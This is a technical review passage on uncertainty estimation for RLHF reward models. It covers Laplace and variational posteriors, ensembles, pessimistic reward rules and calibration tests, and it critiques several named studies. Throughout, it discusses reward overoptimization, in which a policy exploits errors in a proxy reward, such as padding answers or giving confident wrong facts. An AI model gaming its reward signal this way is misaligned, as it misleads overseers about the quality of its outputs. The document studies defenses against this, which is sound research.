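Here θ* is the trained setting and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the adapter weights. If Σ is the approximate covariance of those weights, the variance of the output is

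Λ(x) = g(x)′Σg(x)

This is the last-layer formula with gradients in place of features. It captures uncertainty about how the adapters should change the features, but only for small changes around one trained solution. Yang and colleagues choose the prior precision that maximizes the approximate probability of the training data, averaged over the prior, so they don't need a validation set.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a Bradley-Terry reward model, so that each response gets a normal distribution of rewards. It also combines the method with an ensemble by averaging the members' rewards and treating their errors as independent. Five members with a variance of 1 each then have a combined standard deviation of 0.45, even if their predicted rewards are far apart. Independence is hard to justify for models trained on the same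 comparisons. If the members are five approximations to one posterior, the combined variance should be the average of their variances plus the variance of their predicted rewards, so the standard deviation should be at least 1.

Variational methods learn the uncertainty during training instead of adding it afterward. The developer chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights, and training looks for the member q that maximizes

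expected log-likelihood of the data under q − KL(q, prior)

*BLoB* (2024) estimates uncertainty for low-rank adapters, whose weight update is the product BA, by learning a mean and a variance for each entry of A and treating the entries as independent. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the resulting posterior over the full weight matrix has no variance outside the few directions that B can produce. Ordinary training of B therefore determines which uncertainty the model can represent.

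Treating the weights as independent can hide the kind of uncertainty that overoptimization exploits. In a variant of the example, feature two measures detail, and in all 100 comparisons one response exceeds the other by one unit in both length and detail. H then has 26 in both diagonal entries and 25 in the other two. The comparisons determine the combined effect of length and detail but can't separate the two, so the Laplace approximation gives the weight on length a standard deviation of √(26/51), or 0.71. The best approximation with independent weights gives 1/√26, or 0.20. A policy that learned to pad its answers without adding detail would therefore look much safer than it is.

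Most work on Bayesian adapters has used multiple-choice and similar tasks. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which uses a more flexible variational family, leaves RLHF to future work. A variational method can also put its distribution on the preference instead of on weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model that reads a few example preferences along with each new pair of responses. The model outputs the mean and concentration of a distribution over the probability that one response beats the other. The concentration is higher when the model is more confident.

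Hong and colleagues prove that when the network can choose these outputs freely for each pair, the best concentration with a uniform prior is 2 + 1/κ, where κ is the weight on the KL term, which they reduce as the number of example preferences grows. With κ = 1/16, the best concentration is 18, whether the training data contain one similar comparison or a thousand. A real network shares its weights across pairs, so its confidence can vary with the input, but the loss does not tie that confidence to the amount of relevant training data.

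### Ensembles of whole models

In an ensemble of whole reward models, every weight can differ between members. Members are usually trained with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights of new layers and the order of the training data. They share an architecture, a loss function and usually a pretrained model, which is one reason they can all make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues also built an ensemble in which each member was pretrained separately, which takes more compute.

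An ensemble samples the outcomes of a training procedure, and depending on the procedure, these may be less spread out than the posterior. Samplawski and colleagues write that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior, but the linear heads with different seeds had no spread where the posterior's standard deviation was 1.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much epistemic uncertainty ensembles capture in next-token prediction. They pooled the members' predictions and called the resulting drop in loss the visible part of the epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part is the error that remains after pooling, including anything the architecture is too small to represent. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part appears to shrink faster, so ensembles of larger models would reveal a larger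 share of their error.

They also tested what happens when members share part of their training. If b/T is the shared fraction, the proportion of disagreement lost is roughly

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Models that share the first half of training disagree about 63 percent less than fully independent models. Sharing the first 90 percent would reduce disagreement by about 82 percent, though this is an extrapolation, since the latest branching point tested was 62.5 percent of the way through training. Pairs of LoRA adapters disagreed between a quarter and half as much as pairs of fully trained models that branched from the same checkpoint. Adding a penalty to force disagreement mostly made the individual models worse.

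These figures may not apply to reward models, which train on different data after branching. But reward models usually branch after pretraining is complete, so a small spread among them is weak evidence that they are right.

### Heads that predict a variance

Some reward models directly output a distribution over rewards for each response. The distribution's width mainly measures how much the labels vary, though it can be mistaken for posterior uncertainty. For the retirement-card verses, such a model should learn a wide distribution because raters split evenly. It has no labels for the Welsh contract answers, so both the width and the predicted reward there are extrapolations.

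*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses linear layers on frozen features to predict quantiles of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction below the rating nine times as heavily as one equally far above it. Minimizing this loss gives a prediction that about a tenth of ratings exceed. A small network then weights the qualities according to the prompt. Dorka says that the method models aleatoric uncertainty.

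Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each rating R. Training by maximum likelihood fits s to the spread of the ratings. Their other method samples a score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the rating. The average loss is then (μ − R)² + s², which is smallest when s is zero, so this method does not train s to reflect disagreement. It nevertheless scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark, with 92.9 against 91.7 from the same base model. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues use an ensemble of three such models and take the largest difference between their rewards.

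Variance is harder to learn from comparisons than from ratings. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a normal distribution of rewards and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the distributions of the two responses being compared. Training lowers the variances when the model predicts a pair correctly and raises them when it predicts wrongly. But the choices for a single pair aren't enough to determine the variances, because a difference in mean reward of 1 with no variance gives the same preference probability, 73 percent, as a difference of 2 when each reward has a standard deviation of about 1.95.

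Sun and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, rather than by the standard deviation itself. When they flipped a growing share of the training labels, this measure rose until half were flipped and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. They also found more uncertainty on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat, while a five-model ensemble showed little difference. This is some evidence that the measure also responds to unfamiliar text. However, overlap also rises when a dataset's responses have similar mean rewards, and averages over whole datasets don't distinguish between the two explanations.

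Another problem with the overlap measure is that, during optimization, it will assign low uncertainty to a response that the reward model greatly overrates, because that response will score far above the others. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal, but only 0.14 when their means are 4 apart. The response's uncertainty will stay low until the policy's other responses score similarly high.

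### The constant that comparisons leave free

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards can make ensemble members seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them −3 and −4. Both predict that 73 percent of raters prefer the first response, yet their scores for it have a standard deviation of 3.5. Taking the lower score for each response would always use the second member's score.

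The Bayesian last layer has the same problem. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in Δz, so comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty about its weight. In the original example, let feature two mark legal prompts instead of counting citations. Two legal responses that differ by one unit of length might have features (1, 1) and (0, 1). The standard deviations of their rewards are 1.02 and 1.00, but the standard deviation of the difference between the rewards is only 0.20. *RewardUQ* calculates the range of plausible preferences by comparing one response's highest plausible reward with the other's lowest. This adds the two uncertainties together, which would make the range here about ten times too wide.

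One cure is to add a centering term to the training loss, as Eisenstein and colleagues do:

η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

The term pulls the average reward of each training pair toward zero without penalizing the difference. The coefficient η has to be small because, when a prompt has three or more responses and every pair is compared, the pairs can all average zero only if every reward is zero. Centering also applies only to the training prompts, so members' rewards may still be offset by different constants on unfamiliar prompts.

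The other solution is to calculate uncertainty on reward differences. For an ensemble, the developer takes each member's score for a response and subtracts that member's score for a reference response to the same prompt, or its average score over all the candidates, before measuring disagreement. For the Bayesian last layer, Δz replaces z in the formula for u. This removes the constant exactly on every prompt, but the resulting uncertainty is relative to the chosen reference, so it can't show whether one prompt's responses are better than another's. Models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity scores, need neither solution because the ratings set the reward's level.

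## Optimizing a pessimistic reward

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate for each response must decide how much reward to subtract for it. If the posterior is correct and the developer cares only about average quality, the right amount is zero, so the reason to use a penalty is either risk aversion or distrust of the posterior. Researchers have tried several penalty formulas, and most of their experiments show less overoptimization. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty estimates themselves.

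### The rules

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores that an ensemble gives to one response. If μ is the mean of the scores and σ² is their variance, the rules are

mean rule: μ

worst-case rule: the lowest score

variance rule: μ − λσ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead, which gives μ − kσ. If the posterior is normal, this is a quantile. With k = 1.64, for example, the true reward exceeds it with 95 percent probability. The multiplier k also keeps its meaning when the scale of the rewards changes. If every reward doubles, σ doubles too but σ² quadruples, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance.

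Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 2 while two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the lowest score is −2, the variance is 2.56 and the standard deviation is 1.6. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives −0.08, and the standard deviation rule with k = 1 gives −0.4. If all ten models score a duller response at 0.5, the mean rule picks the disputed response, while the lowest-score, variance and standard deviation rules pick the duller one.

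### One formula for all the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the lower scores before averaging them, but pays for moving the weights away from where they started. Let member i have score rᵢ and starting weight pᵢ, which is 1/10 in the example. The adversary chooses new weights qᵢ to minimize

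Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new and old weights, and β is its price. To solve this, let C = Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢ/β) and wᵢ = pᵢe^(−rᵢ/β)/C. Then rᵢ = −β log(wᵢ/pᵢ) − β log C, and substituting this into the expression turns it into

β × KL(q, w) − β log C

The KL divergence is zero when q = w and positive otherwise, so the adversary chooses w. The result is

pessimistic reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

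where the expectation is over the ensemble or the posterior. When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the formula gives the worst case. In between, it has the expansion

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) is exact.

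The disputed response is far from normal, and the variance rule can go wrong in both directions.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At β = 1, the variance rule is too lenient because it does not account for how far the two low scores lie below the rest. At β = 0.25, it gives −3.92, so it would rank the disputed response below one that all ten members score −3, even though every member scores the disputed response −2 or higher. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by one less than the number of members, which would give −4.49.)

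The same paper also derives a formula in which uncertainty increases the effective reward instead of reducing it. The ideal policy for a known reward r multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β). Averaging this factor over the posterior gives an effective reward of β log E[e^(r/β)]. Neither formula gives the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, because that objective is linear in the reward and so depends only on the mean reward.

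The pessimistic formula suits a risk-averse developer whose utility for a reward r is −e^(−r/β). It gives the certain reward that this developer would value as much as the uncertain one. On this reading, β depends on how harmful bad responses are.

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer number to tune, though they note that the two play different roles. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL weight of 0.01 and λ values of 0.1 and 0.5, whereas the formula prescribes λ = 50 for that weight. A tuned λ may be compensating for miscalibrated variances, as Hahami and colleagues suggest, in which case it doesn't measure the developer's caution.

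### Five members are very few

Hahami and colleagues point out that for normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from K ensemble members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)). With five members, this error is about 71 percent, and the estimate has a 95 percent chance of falling between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance. Reducing the error to 10 percent would take 201 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the later terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate.

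Selection makes these errors worse because an optimizer that compares thousands of responses will favor those whose estimated variance is too low by chance. The penalty is therefore subject to its own optimizer's curse. The rules also can't account for a low score that no member of the ensemble gives. If one training run in five produces a model that scores the disputed response −2, a five-member ensemble has a 33 percent chance of containing no such model, in which case every rule gives the response the full 2.

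### What a lower bound guarantees

Choosing the response with the highest lower bound comes with a guarantee, provided the bounds are correct. Let r̂(y) be the predicted reward of response y, r(y) its true reward and α(y) the half-width of its interval. Assume that |r(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ α(y) for every response the search can reach, and let s be the response with the highest value of r̂ − α. Then for any alternative y′,

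r(s) ≥ r̂(s) − α(s) ≥ r̂(y′) − α(y′) ≥ r(y′) − 2α(y′)

The first inequality holds because the interval for s is correct, the second because s has the highest lower bound, and the third because the interval for y′ is correct. The selected response is therefore at most 2α(y′) worse than y′.

The uncertainty of the selected response doesn't appear in this limit. If the developer instead picks the response t with the highest predicted reward, the same reasoning gives a limit of α(y′) + α(t). This can be large because the search may well pick a response unlike any in the reward model's training data.

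Suppose a plain answer has a predicted reward of 1 with a half-width of 0.2, and a strange one has a predicted reward of 3 with a half-width of 4. The lower bounds are 0.8 and −1, so the developer picks the plain answer and gets a reward of at least 0.8. Choosing by predicted reward would pick the strange answer, which might be worth only −1. But it might also be worth 7, and the guarantee only caps the loss from passing it over at 8. Choosing by lower bound protects the developer from doing much worse than a well-understood alternative, but it can miss an excellent response when there is little data about it.

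The intervals must all be correct at once, because the search picks the response with the highest lower bound, and a response whose interval is too optimistic is likely to have it. If each interval independently has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that 100 of them are all correct is 0.6 percent. With 12,500 responses, about 625 intervals would be wrong.

If the errors are independent and normal with known standard deviations, widening the intervals moderately solves this. A half-width of 1.96 standard deviations covers one response with 95 percent probability, and a half-width of 4.6 standard deviations covers 12,500 responses at once with the same probability.

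Reinforcement learning is harder because the policy can produce responses that nobody listed in advance. With a Bayesian last layer, a developer can cover every possible response by using a single region of weights that contains the true weights with 95 percent probability. The half-width of each response's interval is then 2.45 standard deviations with two features and about 65 with 4,096, the number in a typical 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Such a large penalty would rule out almost any change to the policy. In practice, developers choose a much smaller multiplier based on experimental results, so the 95 percent guarantee no longer applies. Even the wide intervals cover only uncertainty about the last layer, so they don't account for a quality that the features fail to capture.

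The worst-case rule's bound holds under a weaker condition, that at least one member doesn't overestimate the response's reward. If five members each had an independent 50 percent chance of overestimating each response, all five would overestimate about 390 of 12,500 responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that real members share some of their errors, so the number could be much higher.

### Tests with ensembles

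Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in the main experiments they flipped 25 percent of those labels. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

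The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, for a KL divergence of about 8.4 by the usual formula. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when responses were chosen by the mean rule or a single reward model, but not when they were chosen by the worst-case or variance rule. Compared with the average single model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 75 percent with noisy labels and about 30 percent with clean ones.

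Much of the benefit came from averaging several models. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean rule's choices beat those of single models on gold score 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the worst-case rule and 58.2 percent for the variance rule. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean rule won 72.3 percent of the time and the variance rule 73.8 percent.

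Pessimism made a bigger difference when Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). With the largest reward models, the variance rule won 63.1 percent of comparisons and the mean rule won 56.2 percent. Disagreement within the ensemble rose by about 150 percent during training under the mean rule, but only about 20 percent under the variance rule. This suggests that the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed, as intended.

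In PPO, both conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The results with clean labels are less informative. Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimization in best-of-n without flipping labels, so the conservative rules had little to prevent there.

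### Tests with a posterior around one model

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace-LoRA reward model in a similar setup, with a 70-million-parameter reward model and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared a penalty based on the variance with one based on the standard deviation. The ordinary reward model led to overoptimization at large n, and both penalties improved the gold score. The variance penalty may have been slightly better at low KL divergence.

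An ensemble without a penalty also did much better than a single model. Adding the Laplace penalty improved the ensemble further, even though that penalty ignores disagreement between members. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to RLHF, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply pessimism to the whole policy instead of to each response. Their method, AdvPO, puts a confidence region around the weights of the reward model's last layer and looks for the single set of weights in that region that makes the policy look worst. It measures the policy against reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of the references. The worst weights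 then lower the policy's advantage over the references by

b√(g′M⁻¹g)

where b is the size of the region and M summarizes the features in the preference data.

This penalty is smaller than the average of separate penalties on each response, because errors can cancel. Suppose the reward for citing court cases is uncertain, and half the policy's responses cite one more case than the references while the other half cite one fewer. The reward for every response is uncertain, but any error in the weight on citations raises the reward for one half by as much as it lowers the reward for the other. The average reward is unaffected, so AdvPO subtracts nothing. This suits a developer who cares about average quality, but it offers little protection against individual bad answers.

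AdvPO can treat a feature as well understood just because it is common. It builds the matrix M by summing zz′ over every response in the preference data, where z is the response's list of features, instead of using the difference between the two responses in each pair. Suppose there are 100 comparisons and every response cites three cases. The comparisons then give no information about how much citations matter, so the Bayesian last layer with a prior precision of 1 keeps a standard deviation of 1 for the weight on citations. But if length is measured from its average, M's entry for citations is 1 + 200 × 9 = 1,801, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.02 before multiplying by b.

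Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a gold model of 13 billion parameters and a reward model and policy of 7 billion each. The estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew, and AdvPO prevented the fall in gold reward seen with ordinary PPO. They then trained reward models on real human preferences, and judged the final policies with both GPT-4 and human labels because GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the answers. The table gives the percentages of AdvPO's responses that won and lost; the rest were ties.

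| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31, 20 | 75, 18 |
| PPO with the same references | 35.5, 25 | 55, 39 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5, 30.5 | 74, 17 |
| A separate penalty on each response | 36, 24.5 | 67, 30 |

On summaries, AdvPO leads PPO by 57 percentage points, but by only 16 when PPO has the same references. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the references, which give the policy extra information about good answers. The last row also mixes the effect of the references with the effect of pessimism about the whole policy, because the method with separate penalties had no references. Comparing that method with AdvPO without references would show whether pessimism about the whole policy is better, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

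### Work since 2025

The experiments with ensembles, Laplace-LoRA and AdvPO date from 2023 and 2024 and used policies with at most 7 billion parameters, so they are better evidence that pessimism can work than of how much it would help a current model.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and change the KL penalty. In their method, the training objective for a sampled response is

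predicted reward − σ² × log(new probability / starting probability)

so changing the probability of a response costs more where its reward is uncertain. They state that the ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/(βσ²)), where β is a constant. This can't be right, because adding the same number to every reward changes that policy without changing which policy the objective favors.

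In the true solution, the penalty moves the policy away from uncertain responses, as well as limiting how far it moves toward them. If two responses have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities but variances of 1 and 100, the objective is highest when the first has a probability of 81 percent and the second 19 percent.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with their method for each setup. In one setup, the policy was GPT-2, the uncertainty came from ten heads on a shared 2-billion-parameter network, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward was similar, at 0.31 for PPO and 0.34 for the new method. But the variance between training runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that scored below the starting policy fell from 29 to 5 percent. Both reductions matter to a developer who can do only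 one training run.

The cause of the lower variation between runs is less certain. Ordinary PPO in this comparison has a KL weight of 1, while the new method's weight is σ², which averaged more than 4 on benchmark responses. A stronger penalty keeps every policy closer to the starting point and so reduces variation, even if the penalty doesn't depend on where the uncertainty lies. A baseline with a constant penalty of the same average strength would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of using the uncertainty estimates.

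In six further setups, a large language model judge gave each response an interval of scores, and the researchers drew the training reward at random from that interval. They used the midpoint as the true reward, so the training rewards were correct on average by construction. These setups test whether the method works with random noise, but not whether it works when the judge makes systematic errors.

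Newer proposals differ in what they count as uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, by Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), builds the reward from a small number of non-negative factors to reduce the influence of length and style, and reports substantially less overoptimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for both the model's uncertainty and uncertainty in the preferences. Discounting for uncertain preferences needs care because it can penalize harmless disagreement. If raters split evenly between a jokey and a solemn retirement verse, the penalty will steer the policy toward blander verses.

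### A contrary result

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy at three strengths of KL penalty, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference data without a separate reward model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured its accuracy on grade-school math problems. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 with the weakest penalty to 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

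"Conservatism" in this paper means staying close to the starting policy during DPO, and the later stage maximizes the plain mean of the ensemble, so the experiment doesn't test pessimism about uncertain rewards. It also can't isolate the effect of the DPO training, because the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage depends on the DPO setting.

The evidence for the paradox itself is also weak. Three values would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance, yet the paper reports a p-value below 0.05. The damage measure adds up the periods when the proxy reward has grown more than accuracy, each relative to its starting value. For most of the training, accuracy had grown more.

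In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about one ten-millionth. The proposed mechanism also has a problem. The paper states that a stronger KL penalty makes the policy's output less varied, but the proof in its appendix shows the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions.

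### Whether a gold model makes the task easier

Most of the favorable evidence comes from experiments in which one reward model (the gold model) labels the data for another (the proxy). This is probably easier than learning from people. The gold model's labels follow a single scoring function, so the assumption that all raters share one reward is true before any labels are flipped. The proxy's errors then come mainly from limited data, limited model size and extrapolation, which disagreement between models has some chance of revealing. But if human raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every model in the ensemble can learn that preference, and their agreement will hide the error.

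Human disagreement depends on the subject, the rater and how close the answers are, so it can push the reward model in a particular direction. Random flips don't reproduce this problem. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, they were as likely to flip the label on a pair with a clearly better answer as the label on a close call.

The gold model can also miss failures. Coste and colleagues asked their policies for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The one trained with the variance rule wrote a more readable answer, but placed the airport "about 70 miles east" of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues cite answers like this one as strong qualitative results, and a gold model that can't check distances wouldn't lower its score for the error.

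Other features of these experiments make the task harder. The reward models were often tiny, and one with 44 million parameters, trained with a quarter of its labels flipped, probably makes more errors than a model a developer would use today. This leaves more overoptimization for a penalty to prevent, so the penalty's gains in these experiments could be larger than in practice.

AdvPO's test on human preferences is the best evidence here that the benefit extends beyond artificial labels. On dialogue, AdvPO beat PPO with the same references by about 10 percentage points, with nearly 40 percent of comparisons tied. But Zhang and colleagues compared only the finished policies. Researchers would need new human ratings at many points during optimization, including well past the point where an ordinary reward model starts to fail, to learn whether pessimism prevents overoptimization as judged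 by people.

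## Calibration on held-out preferences and what it leaves untested

Human ratings of optimized responses are expensive, so developers usually test uncertainty estimates on held-out preferences, which are comparisons kept out of the training data. A reward model can do well on this test and still have bad estimates for the responses that optimization selects. This is confusing partly because people use "calibrated" for several different properties, and a model can have some without the others.

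| Property | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Raters choose an answer in 70 percent of the pairs where the model gives it a 70 percent chance | Expected calibration error |
| Correct coverage | 90 percent intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time | Share of intervals that contain it |
| Informative ranking | Errors tend to be larger where the estimated uncertainty is larger | Rank correlation between uncertainty and error |
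| Calibration after selection | Predictions and intervals stay accurate for the responses that optimization picks | New labels on those responses |

A pessimistic reward relies most on informative ranking, and it needs that ranking to hold among high-scoring responses.

### How the measures work

To calculate the expected calibration error, a developer sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and takes

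Σ (n_b/n) × |f_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b, p_b is the average prediction and f_b is how often raters made the predicted choice. Suppose 600 of 1,000 comparisons have an average prediction of 0.60 and raters made that choice 57 percent of the time. The other 400 have an average of 0.90, and raters made that choice 82 percent of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.05.

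The order of two responses is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts every comparison in both orders. A model that gives every response a 50 percent chance of being preferred then has a calibration error of exactly zero, although it can't tell good responses from bad ones.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20 percent of one kind and 40 percent of the other, the forecast is right on average but wrong for each kind. A reward model could similarly be overconfident about legal advice and underconfident about recipes, and still have a perfect calibration plot.

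*RewardUQ* also gives each preference probability a lower and an upper bound. If l_b is the average lower bound in a bin, the error of the lower bounds is

Σ (n_b/n) × max(l_b − f_b, 0)

The error of the upper bounds is defined symmetrically, and it has the same value because every comparison appears in both orders. Bounds of 0 and 1 always give an error of zero, so the measure doesn't penalize bounds for being too wide. It can also miss bounds that are always wrong. Suppose every pair in a bin has bounds of 0.6 and 0.8, but the true probability is 0.5 for half the pairs and 0.9 for the rest. Raters make the predicted choice 70 percent of the time, so the error is zero, yet no interval contains the true probability. Measuring coverage properly would require many raters for each pair.

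For the rank correlation, the developer sorts the comparisons once by uncertainty and once by error. If d is the difference between a comparison's two positions and there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Doubling every uncertainty changes the intervals' coverage but not the correlation.

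### An early warning

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) first clearly warned that well-calibrated probabilities can come with poor uncertainty estimates. They trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The members all started from the same pretrained language model but differed in the starting weights of the last layer and in which random half of the data they used.

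The predicted probabilities matched the raters' choices well, and the match improved with larger models and more data. To test the disagreement between ensemble members, Gleave and Irving used active learning, in which an algorithm chose which 4,096 comparisons to label from a pool of about 93,000. Labels for the most disputed pairs helped no more than labels for random pairs, though they should have if disagreement reveals what the ensemble has yet to learn. Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50 percent didn't help either, perhaps because many of these were close calls on which the raters' labels were mostly noise.

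Active learning can fail even when the uncertainty estimates are good, for example if all the comparisons are about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving also tested the estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. They defined the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability. The rank correlation between disagreement within the ensemble and this error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42.

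A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13 percent of the variation in the ranks. If uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution, the more uncertain of two random comparisons has the larger error about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of ensemble members might be enough, but this seems doubtful. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from 42 members has a relative error of only 22 percent, so adding more would remove little noise. Their main explanation, that fine-tuning from one pretrained model leaves the members too similar, is more convincing. In earlier work, where researchers trained the models from scratch, a similar method improved active learning in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks.

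The experiment covers one task and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. It also doesn't count errors that the ensemble shares with the model used as ground truth, so the correlation with errors could be lower if people judged them.

### A comparison of four estimators

*RewardUQ* compared an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The training sets had 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the test set was RewardBench. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general-purpose language models, and others were reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons.

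The expected calibration error was usually below 0.1 and the error of the bounds below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of heads on a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where the error of the bounds rose sharply.

A small error in the bounds is weak evidence of correct coverage. The bounds for the Bayesian last layer were only half a standard deviation from the predicted reward, a range that contains 38 percent of a normal distribution. The bounds for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout were two standard deviations away.

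To rank the estimators, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and is confident about 400 of the correct ones and 40 of the mistakes. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or about 0.37.

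The Bayesian last layer scored best most often but lost to the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. The choice of base model affected scores more than the choice of estimator. Methods that freeze the features did much better when they started from an existing reward model. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models.

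*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates without the complications of policy training. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the estimator that scores best on RewardBench may not be the most resistant to optimization.

### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction can give almost any model intervals with guaranteed coverage. The developer sets aside some responses with known ratings and records how far the model's prediction is from each rating. With 999 such responses, a 90 percent interval uses the 900th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, the interval for a new response is its predicted rating plus or minus 0.8.

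The guarantee requires the new response to be exchangeable with the 999 calibration responses, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new response's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the intervals will be wider. The 90 percent is an average over responses, so coverage could be 100 percent on the easiest four fifths and 50 percent on the rest.

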